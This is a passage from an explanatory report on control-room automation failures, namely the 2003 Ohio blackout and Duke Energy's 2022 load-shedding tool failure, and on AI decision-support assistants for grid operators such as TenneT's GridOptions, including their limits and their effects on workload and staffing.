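The experiments give very different values for *c*. Fifteen of the 16 tired students in Berlin rejected the wrong diagnosis. If operators did equally well and went on to find the right cause, *c* would be 0.94, and even the poor aid would reduce a tired operator's error probability from 0.17 to about 0.02. In the study by Clegg and colleagues, the share of correct repairs after wrong advice was 0.17. If *c* were that low, the error probability would be 0.174 and the aid would be useless. Thorough training may account for much of the difference.

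The unaided figure of 0.17 is also doubtful. The Berlin students were as accurate tired as rested when they worked without the aid, perhaps because they had practised every type of fault. On familiar problems, fatigue may therefore cause fewer errors for an aid to prevent than SPAR-H implies. An aid could help more with unfamiliar problems, but it is also most likely to get those wrong.

A grid company would need to measure *r* under emergency conditions, because software that is right 95% of the time in ordinary weather might be right only 80% of the time in a severe storm. It could estimate *c* by including a few wrong diagnoses in simulator drills, some of them at 4 a.m. near the end of a run of night shifts.

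## Emergencies in which the automation failed: Ohio in 2003 and the Carolinas in 2022

In August 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had no warning that their alarms had stopped working, unlike the students in the Berlin experiment, who knew when their aid had stopped. The operators worked without alarms for nearly an hour and a half before one of them told the computer staff that something was wrong. Within half an hour of that call, a blackout was spreading across an area with about 50 million people. In December 2022, the software that Duke Energy used to rotate outages in the Carolinas stopped responding, and customers who should have lost power for at most half an hour lost it for hours. Investigators did not list fatigue among the causes of either event, so both show how a failure of automation can affect operators who may have been well rested.

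### An afternoon without alarms

FirstEnergy operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from logs and recorded telephone calls. At 1:31 p.m. a 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland disconnected, and FirstEnergy had to import more power over its lines. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data queued behind that alarm, and the control room received no more alarms.

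The rest of the computer system still collected valid readings. Operators who knew about the failure could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

At 2:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds to update. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

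Three major lines then failed within 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating.

| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:27 | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. The neighbouring utility AEP calls at 2:32, and the operator reports seeing nothing |
| 3:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
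| 3:19 | | AEP calls again. The operator sees no alarms and concludes that there is no problem |
| 3:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | No alarm |
| 3:35 | Power plants notice voltage spikes | Plants call, and operators suspect a problem on someone else's grid |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton line fails for good | At 3:42 an operator tells computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
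| 4:05 | Sammis–Star line disconnects | The blackout begins to spread beyond Ohio |

FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have caught problems that FirstEnergy missed. MISO used a state estimator to turn raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid for contingency analysis. At about 12:15, the estimator gave a bad result because its model showed a disconnected line as working. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes and corrected the model, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

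Staff discovered this at about 2:40, but the estimator failed again because another line outside MISO's area had disconnected. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and 20 minutes passed before a call to PJM corrected the mistake. The tools were not running automatically again until 4:04, two minutes before the cascade. MISO still considered them under development at the time.

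MISO's alarms showed the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line only as a change in the position of certain breakers. Operators had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and MISO did not discover the loss until that evening.

### What operators could not see and what they misjudged

FirstEnergy's operators can hardly be blamed for not reacting to the first line failure, since they had no alarm and investigators found no evidence that they knew about it before the blackout. The computer staff had more information, because the system paged them automatically when the remote terminals failed and again when each server failed. At 3:08 they restarted the main server, and a diagnostic check showed every process running. But the alarm software was still frozen, and the computer staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were working.

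FirstEnergy's operators made an error of judgement in responding to AEP's calls. AEP had evidence from its own end of the Star–South Canton line that the line had disconnected at 2:27. The operators discussed this among themselves with some concern at 2:51, then dropped it because their own system showed nothing. This was automation bias, since they treated the lack of any indication on their system as evidence against AEP's report. An operator checked the breaker positions only when AEP reported at 3:45 that the line was out for good. The same check on the other lines would probably have revealed the Harding–Chamberlin failure at any time after 3:05.

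The operators also rarely shared what they heard. The person responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, each kept a separate handwritten log, and the room had no wall map of the grid. When PJM called at 3:56 about an overload on the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy still thought the problem was elsewhere: "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

Some errors were unrelated to the missing alarms. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis after losing the generator at 1:31, 43 minutes before the alarms stopped, and did not routinely run such studies. Once the operators knew that voltage was falling and lines were overloaded, they did not declare an emergency or shed load. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts (about 12% of FirstEnergy's load) around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected could have prevented the wider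 blackout. The operators had roughly 20 minutes to do this, starting at 3:45, but the company could disconnect few circuits remotely, so even a prompt decision might have come too late.

The late decision not to restart the computer system completely was more defensible. Computer staff considered a restart to bring back the alarms, but the operators feared losing the functions that still worked while the grid was in danger.

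The Task Force names four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its grid's weaknesses, inadequate situation awareness, overgrown trees, and weak support from the reliability coordinators. Fatigue is not among them, and the errors happened in mid-afternoon. Yet the operators stuck to a wrong diagnosis as evidence against it grew, much like the sleep-deprived players in Harrison and Horne's business game. If the same calls had come at 3 a.m., an investigator could easily have blamed fatigue.

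NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, without counting the alarm processor's failure as a cause. This is reasonable for the trees, which FirstEnergy could have cut, but harsher on the operators, who made their worst decisions because they received no alarms and had no reason to expect the alarms to fail.

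### Christmas Eve in the Carolinas

Winter Storm Elliott disabled power plants across the eastern United States in December 2022. According to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), grid companies in the south-east had to cut more than 5,400 megawatts of demand in total, the largest controlled cut ever on the eastern grid. Duke Energy, which runs two adjoining grids in the Carolinas, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress, had to rotate outages for the first time.

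Duke's forecasting software was the first of its automated systems to fail. On the morning of 23 December, Duke expected the next day's demand to peak at 33,273 megawatts. According to the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023), demand would have peaked at about 36,543 without load shedding and other emergency reductions, so the forecast was 9% too low. The software relied on past demand and had no example of such cold so early in the winter, on a holiday weekend. Duke's meteorologists had warned on 22 December that the models would underestimate the effect of wind combined with cold. Demand exceeded predictions on the 23rd, but Duke still did not update its peak forecast for the 24th. Most grid companies in the storm's path also underestimated demand. FERC and NERC found that the two companies with the smallest errors for 24 December had added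 a margin to their forecasts in case the models were wrong.

When Duke ran out of power, it turned to its Rotational Load Shed tool. Operators enter the number of megawatts to cut. The software chooses local circuits, disconnects them, reconnects them after 15 to 30 minutes and moves the outage to other circuits. Duke had used the tool since 2017 and had tested it on 12 December, according to INDY Week.

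At Duke Energy Carolinas, the tool cut 400 megawatts at 6:27 a.m. and made two more cuts of 300 megawatts each at about 7:00. At 7:54 operators asked for another 300, and the tool failed. They disabled it and kept the total at 1,000 megawatts. At Duke Energy Progress, the tool cut 600 megawatts at 6:50 but stopped responding seven minutes later, as it tried to reconnect customers. Operators there cut the next 200 megawatts by hand, and at 7:52 they disconnected about 111 megawatts directly from the high-voltage grid. On both grids, staff then had to restore power to customers manually.

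The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff traces the failures to a software update that conflicted with Duke's other programs. Duke had tested the tool only in simulation, to avoid cutting off real customers, and had never simulated cuts as large as those it needed that morning. Duke has since installed a patch and tested it, also in simulation.

About 500,000 customers lost power in the two states, according to WUNC's *'We own what happened'* (2023). In South Carolina, the outages affected 94,893 customers and lasted just under three hours on average, nearly six times the 30-minute maximum the tool was meant to enforce, and some lasted more than 10 hours. Duke's orders to shed load ended by about 10 a.m., but it took until 4 p.m. to restore power to about 95% of customers, and the last got theirs back at 7:34 the next morning.

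The failure harmed customers in two ways. First, it concentrated the outages on fewer people, whereas rotation spreads the same total outage among more of them. If a company has to keep the same number of megawatts off from 6:30 to 10 a.m., half-hour turns divide those 3.5 hours among seven groups of customers. Without rotation, one group has no power in the cold for the whole period. Second, the outages after 10 a.m. no longer helped balance the grid, and people were waiting only for someone to reconnect them.

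Restoring power by hand was slow partly because staff had so many circuits to switch. INDY Week reports that 234 circuits were off by 6:45 a.m. To turn 234 circuits back on and another 234 off every half hour, staff would have to make about 16 switching actions a minute (468 in total), a pace that even an expert crew would struggle to keep up.

The regulator attributed the outages to five causes: poor forecasting and planning, failed power plants, cancelled purchases from neighbours, failures at plants serving other utilities, and the failed tool. It did not list fatigue, but the tool failed at the end of the night, so any night-shift operators still on duty had to take on a lot of manual work when they were likely to be most tired.

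### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the best-known explanation of why people struggle when automation stops. It draws mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Its argument has four premises, and the two blackouts support some of them more than others.

Designers automate the routine work they can specify and leave operators with the hard cases, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Ohio partly fits this pattern, because the alarm software had taken over watching thousands of readings, and when it failed, the operators had to do that job in an emergency. But they had been busy that afternoon getting power plants to support voltage, so they were not idle supervisors. The Carolinas case fits less well because Duke had automated the rare emergency task itself.

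**People lose skills that they do not practise.** Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner, and that people recall knowledge less easily the less often they use it. Later operators of an automated plant also lack the manual experience that the first ones can draw on. Neither blackout is good evidence for this loss of skill, because the operators did not have the relevant experience to lose. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. Duke's operators had never rotated outages in a real emergency. At most, having a tool to rotate outages may have given Duke less reason to practise doing it by hand.

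**People who are not in control lose track of what is happening.** An operator running a process by hand remembers predictions and past decisions as well as readings, and this mental picture takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with a much less complete picture. In Ohio, 24 minutes passed between the first report that the computers were failing and the loss of the Sammis–Star line. That is about as long as Bainbridge's operators spent preparing to take control, but FirstEnergy's grid was already failing during that time. Duke's operators, by contrast, knew that they were short of power and that their tool had stopped, but they needed more people.

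**People cannot reliably watch for rare failures.** Experiments on vigilance suggest that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and Bainbridge asks who will notice if the alarm system itself fails. In Ohio, nobody in the control room reported the alarm failure for 88 minutes. One operator's log has an entry about it at 2:14, but the operator may have written it later. *The Ironies of Automation* also implies that monitoring takes skill, a point that *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates: unskilled people would not know what to look for. FirstEnergy's operators were certified, but certification at the time covered little about emergencies.

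The Ohio case therefore supports the premises about awareness and monitoring, while the Carolinas case mainly supports another of Bainbridge's observations, that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. Fatigue should make an Ohio-type failure harder to catch. The tired students in Berlin were good at checking advice they were shown, but operators get no such advice when their alarms stop working.

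### Practice, alarms for the alarms, and automation that works

To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that is impractical, training them on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so they should teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults. FirstEnergy could usefully have drilled its operators on a neighbour's report of a line failure that their own screens did not show, and the trainer would not have needed to foresee the software fault. The Task Force lists infrequent training in recognising bad data and sharing information as one reason the operators missed the warnings.

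Training would have helped Duke less, because although practice might have made staff faster, they would still have had hundreds of switching actions to carry out. Duke could have prepared for that workload with more staff on call, or with a simpler backup program that only reconnected circuits.

Bainbridge also recommends automation whose failures are obvious, and "alarms on alarms", such as the separate monitors that NERC now requires of reliability coordinators. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's servers did report their own failure, but to computer staff who did not run the grid. After the restart, a diagnostic check confirmed that the alarm program was running, although it was producing no alarms. A more reliable test would send a dummy alarm through the whole system and check that it reached the operators' screens. If FirstEnergy had done this every five minutes, its operators could have known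 of the failure by about 2:20, 45 minutes before the first major line failed for good.

Even when a tool's failure is obvious, operators have to do its work themselves. Duke's operators disabled the tool promptly on both grids, but many customers waited until the afternoon for power.

Defenders of automation can reply that investigators write long reports about its failures but not about alarms that sound on time. Much of Duke's automation worked even on that Christmas Eve. The tool cut 1,000 megawatts at Duke Energy Carolinas before it failed. Earlier that morning, programmes that included remote control of customers' thermostats had reduced demand by an estimated 723 megawatts, although some of that came from businesses that had agreed to cut back. Bainbridge also cites evidence in favour of automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand,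 but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. In another, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, probably because it left them free to think.

This is a good reason to automate, but it does not refute Bainbridge, who is concerned with how people manage when the machine stops. A more reliable machine stops less often, so people get less practice at managing without it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

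FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, although some other utilities did. Relays that measured local voltage could have made at least part of the 1,500-megawatt cut without waiting for an operator to believe what a caller reported.

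## AI assistants for grid operators

Grid companies are now adding AI assistants that recommend one or more plans for fixing a problem and leave the decision to an operator. These assistants fall between the alarm software that failed in Ohio, which gathered information, and Duke Energy's tool in the Carolinas, which disconnected customers by itself. A Dutch control room already uses one, called GridOptions, but most others are still in laboratories or trials. Researchers have tested such tools with people only for short periods.

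### Advice and action

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of dividing work between operators and AI in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Under full human control, the AI collects and combines information and may suggest actions, but only people carry them out. In joint decision-making, the AI and the operator can both decide and act, so each needs to keep track of what the other is doing. Under full AI control, the AI performs whole functions by itself, while the operator coordinates them and is ready to take over if something fails.

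GridOptions leaves full control to people. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that a grid company should give such a tool more authority only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They report that GridOptions still needs a comprehensive risk assessment and measures of its reliability and of the uncertainty in its advice.

Some newer grid software acts on its own, but it is ordinary automation. In *Being in Control*, a thesis on control-room work, Svensson (2025) describes how Nordic grid companies are automating the activation of a type of reserve power that operators used to order mainly by telephone. Electricity trading there is also moving from 60-minute to 15-minute periods, so operators have four times as many periods to balance.

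### How GridOptions makes a plan

The Dutch grid company TenneT developed GridOptions for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks can overload the lines. Operators can relieve an overload by paying power plants to change their output, but rearranging the connections inside substations is cheaper. Lines in a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which changes the routes power takes through the surrounding grid.

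Planning substation arrangements is difficult because there are so many possible plans. If 100 arrangements would work in any given hour, there would be 100²⁴, or 10⁴⁸, ways to pick one for each of 24 hours.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which limits its search to nine substations. It starts in the evening, using TenneT's grid model and forecasts of the next day's generation and demand. Operators can wait about an hour for the result.

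1. The software calculates the flow on every line for each permitted arrangement and each period of the day, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure. It uses a fast approximation that ignores voltage. It leaves out arrangements that open more than three couplers or that would let a single failure cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within the lines' limits for the longest stretches, while making sure that every period has enough of them.
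3. It links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each step from one period to the next has a cost, which rises with the load on the lines, the amount of switching and the number of open couplers. A standard method for finding the shortest route on a map then finds the cheapest sequence. In the example with 100 arrangements an hour, it would have to compare at most 23 × 100 × 100 = 230,000 steps.
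4. It repeats the search many times with different weights on the costs.
5. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 varied ones, including the best in each group on each measure.
6. TenneT's usual simulator checks these plans with a full calculation, and the results appear on a dashboard.

The weights matter because no plan is best in every respect. Suppose plan A has a peak loading of 95% and needs two switching actions, while plan B has a peak of 85% and needs six. If each action counts as much as two percentage points of loading, A scores 95 + 4 = 99 and B scores 85 + 12 = 97, so B is better because its score is lower. If each action counts as three points, A scores 101 and B scores 103, so A is better. GridOptions offers both kinds of plan and leaves the choice to the operator, who may know something that was not in the forecast.

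For each plan, the dashboard shows the highest loading in each hour, with yellow and red warnings, and the number of substations to change. The operator can open a plan to see which lines would come close to their limits and which switches to move. The operator must then organise the switching, because GridOptions cannot do it. Operators prefer to leave all the couplers closed if the grid allows it. When it does not, fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

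TenneT first used the tool to test a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, rather than to generate new plans every evening. Calculating new plans took too long, and the developers feared that having to understand an unfamiliar set each day would overload operators. The developers revised the list about once a month and went through new plans with the operators first. This should suit tired operators, who seem to cope better with familiar problems than with new ones.

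Planning in the evening may also help with fatigue, although TenneT's developers do not make this argument. An operator who decides at 8 p.m. what to switch at 4 a.m. does the hard thinking before the circadian low. A plan with fewer switching actions leaves fewer chances for a slip. But the plan works only if the forecast holds, and a storm can make it useless by midnight.

A list of recommendations can also leave out the best one. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, tested a method that finds every best trade-off within set limits on switching. It treats consecutive hours with the same arrangement as a single block, which greatly shortens the search. On data from a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, the search took less than three minutes once the line flows were known. It found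 plans with little switching and no overloads that a rival method, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, had missed. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare this method with GridOptions, which samples its weights at random and so can also miss good plans. An operator who assumes the list is complete will not look for them.

The fast approximation is another limitation because, as Groeneveld and colleagues caution, a plan without overloads in this calculation may still have unacceptable voltage or be unstable. GridOptions runs a full calculation on its final plans, but its developers say they have not yet made voltage one of the search's goals. The tool would therefore have been little help in Spain in April 2025, when the problem was excess voltage.

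### Assistants still on trial

GridOptions still passes information only from the software to the operator, according to *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). The paper presents a prototype version for emergencies, in which the AI reports a line failure and its urgency. The operator limits the search to the affected region and to five minutes. The AI then looks for plans that would withstand another failure, and the operator chooses one. NERC's rules allow at most 30 minutes to end a breach that threatens a wide area, so a five-minute search would leave at most 25 minutes to judge the plan and carry it out.

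The French grid company RTE is a partner in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. In February 2026, the software was in testing, and its parts were due to be combined on a computer at RTE in April (project presentation, AI4REALNET, 2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that some of these parts will go into a free assistant called AINETUS, including software that learns which actions work and modules that estimate uncertainty. The European Union's research database, CORDIS, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures for the project. The tests include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and researchers have written procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust.

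The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has two assistants at the laboratory stage. It is testing one in a real-time simulation, with partners including the grid company 50Hertz and the manufacturer Siemens (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, *ODAL*). The other, GridCompanion, runs in the institute's model control room and does not interfere with grid operations (VDE dialog, *Grid operations*, 2026).

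Planners at two European grid companies are testing a tool that, like GridOptions, looks for better substation arrangements, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The paper gives the cost of managing congestion as the main commercial reason for such tools. That cost was €2.9 billion in Germany in 2024, much of it for changing the output of power plants. A tool that reduces this cost may also help a tired operator, but its developers have little reason to test whether it does.

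Other assistants use language models, which can answer questions in ordinary prose. A US national laboratory has developed eGridGPT to run on a grid company's own computers, and its presentation *Co-Simulation Meets AI* describes it as guiding operators and engineers. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers GAIA, which helps with dispatch and monitoring but leaves final decisions to people, and DrAgent, which analyses recordings of grid disturbances and explains its reasoning step by step. The review recommends checking the answers of such systems with conventional grid software, because a fluent answer may still break a voltage or equipment limit.

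### The case for a lighter workload

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE argued that control rooms had dealt with each new difficulty by adding screens and alarms, until operators had too much information and hardly any suggestions about what to do. They proposed a single display that would rank tasks by priority and show only the information relevant to each.

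They also wanted to shorten the search for a remedy. Operators at the time mostly thought of possible actions from experience and tried them one by one in a simulator. An assistant could try many more and present the few that worked.

New operators stood to gain the most. Marot and colleagues explain that beginners may concentrate so hard on working out an unfamiliar situation that they miss new information. Even an experienced operator can need months to learn a different part of the grid. Good advice would therefore be especially useful in a long staffing emergency, when retirees or people from other sites fill in, but they are also the least able to tell when the advice is wrong. The proposal itself warned, citing Bainbridge, that operators might come to rely on the assistant and lose their skills.

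Measurements from an Australian control room support the complaint about screens. In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) studied three operators whose experience ranged from less than a year to nearly 30 years. They recorded the operators' heartbeats during drills and ordinary shifts, had them rate their workload, and tracked the eye movements of one operator at a time.

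In one drill, a bushfire led to the separation of two states' networks. An operator with 15 years' experience rated the workload 100 out of 100 and reported being unable to do everything the situation required. Some of the work was finding programs and procedures. The operator had seven screens and needed up to five programs, some of them far apart. Each written procedure was a separate document, and operators had to search for the right one by hand in folders that held hundreds. They also spent much of their time telling the other control centre what they were doing.

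Software could remove some of this work without recommending any action, for example by opening the right procedure beside the right diagram. This would be less risky than giving advice, because an operator can easily see when a procedure is the wrong one. Afzal and colleagues did not test any such aid, and three operators are too few to show how much of the strain came from the screens rather than the emergency. When the fire was first reported, one operator's heartbeat suggested rising stress and another's suggested falling stress.

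### Tests on people

TenneT has tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) had each operator individually work through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight completed the tasks, and four had no difficulty. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

Three of the eight then used the tool more freely, and their workload rating was zero on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen two of the three for doing especially well in the first part. The operators were also looking at forecast congestion and had no emergency to handle. The result shows that the dashboard is easy to use, but not how much work it saves, because nobody measured the same task without it. The test included no poor recommendations, and the researchers acknowledge that a heavier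 workload or more stress might have changed the outcome.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) did compare people with and without AI in a larger experiment, though in a simulated chemical plant. Its 47 participants each dealt with faults in three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures. About half also had a box where the AI showed the likely cause, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and gave the steps to take and the exact control settings.

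| Measure | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Time to react and recover | Shorter |
| Match with the procedure's recommended settings | Closer |
| Alarms | Fewer |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant and consequences of the fault | About the same |
| Situation awareness | Lower |

According to the paper's summary, situation awareness increased with AI, but in its detailed comparison, awareness was lower with AI. The detailed result fits earlier research on automation, in which people worked better and with less effort but knew less about the state of the system. The group without AI also scored higher on overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because the paper defines it by recovery time, and the group with AI recovered faster.

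The AI helped least during floods of alarms, when participants needed it most, because they found it difficult to rescue the plant while also following the recommended settings precisely. Many also rated the AI as additional work, even though the group as a whole reported a lower workload. This may be because they had to watch an extra box, which blinked for acknowledgement whenever the advice changed. The experiment treated the AI's settings as ideal, so it did not test how people respond to bad advice.

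Abbas and colleagues also propose software that would estimate from an operator's actions whether they are about to fail, and offer to take over part of the task. This could help with fatigue, which people often fail to notice in themselves or report. But the software was trained on short sessions in which people struggled for reasons other than fatigue, so it might not recognise someone who is slow after five nights of poor sleep. It would also automate more of the work just when the operator was least able to supervise it.

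Grid operators seem to want automation but worry about the form it will take. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. They said that a less predictable grid needed more active balancing and regarded automation as essential, but they had concerns about its reliability, the stress it might cause and the skills it would demand. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the worry about tool overload matches what the Australian operators experienced. Svensson et al. add that automation may make operators' work more passive and failures harder to handle.

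Developers can address some of these objections by asking operators for their reasons. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators possible switching plans and asked whether they would carry them out and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software. This should reduce the number of useless suggestions, but a rule that makes sense on an ordinary day could filter out a plan that the same operators would accept in an emergency.

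### What a long emergency would add

None of these tests used sleep-deprived operators or lasted longer than a shift. The tired students in Berlin checked their aid's advice more carefully than rested ones, but they worked with a simple system for only one night. A crew using an assistant for weeks would face further problems.

The grid may no longer resemble the one the developers built the tool for. GridOptions calculates flows from physical laws, so it can still predict what would happen on a damaged grid if its model includes the damage. But it draws its shortlist of plans from past days. If a storm or an attack had destroyed two of the nine substations, most of those plans might be impossible, and the operator would have to find a new one without help. Software trained on examples could fail less obviously, by recommending an action that suited the undamaged grid. Duke's forecasting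 software made a similar error when it underestimated demand during unusually early cold.

Language models add the risk of a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Step-by-step reasoning like DrAgent's helps an operator who has the time and knowledge to follow it, but a tired operator may accept it without checking further because it seems sensible. Checking the answer with grid software catches a plan that would overload a line, but not an error in the data about the grid's current state. If the grid model shows a switch as closed when it is open, both the explanation and the check will be wrong. The operator would do better to seek evidence from outside the system, for example by calling the substation.

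An assistant also depends on a steady supply of data. GridOptions passes its data through several programs before the results reach the dashboard. If one of these programs failed, operators might keep seeing the last set of plans, much as FirstEnergy's charts kept drawing the last valid reading. Operators can also load the wrong data themselves. In the TenneT test, they began by choosing which day and which version of the data to load, and everything they saw afterwards depended on that choice. Someone who picked the previous day's forecast at the end of a long shift would see a consistent set of plans for the wrong day. Displaying the data's age prominently would be a simple protection against both errors. Running the assistant on the company's own computers, as planned for eGridGPT, would keep it available if the internet connection failed, but it would still need readings from the substations.

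The most serious risk may be that managers count on the tool when deciding how many operators to employ. RTE's researchers wanted to support operators, not replace them, but a company that has paid for an assistant may expect to save on wages. For example, a control room with five desks needs 20 operators working 42 hours a week to staff it around the clock. If an assistant saved a fifth of the work, the company could manage with four desks and 16 operators. If an epidemic then kept six of them at home, the other ten would each have to work about 67 hours a week.

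| | Weekly hours per operator, assistant working | Weekly hours per operator, assistant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Company kept 20 operators, 14 are well | 48 | 60 |
| Company cut to 16 operators, 10 are well | 67 | 84 |

With all 20 operators, the assistant makes the epidemic easier to cope with. After the cut, the remaining staff work 67 hours a week even if the assistant works perfectly. If it fails, they have to work a 12-hour shift every day, doing by hand a task they have had little recent reason to practise. The company could instead keep all 20 operators and use the hours the assistant saves for days off and for drills without it.
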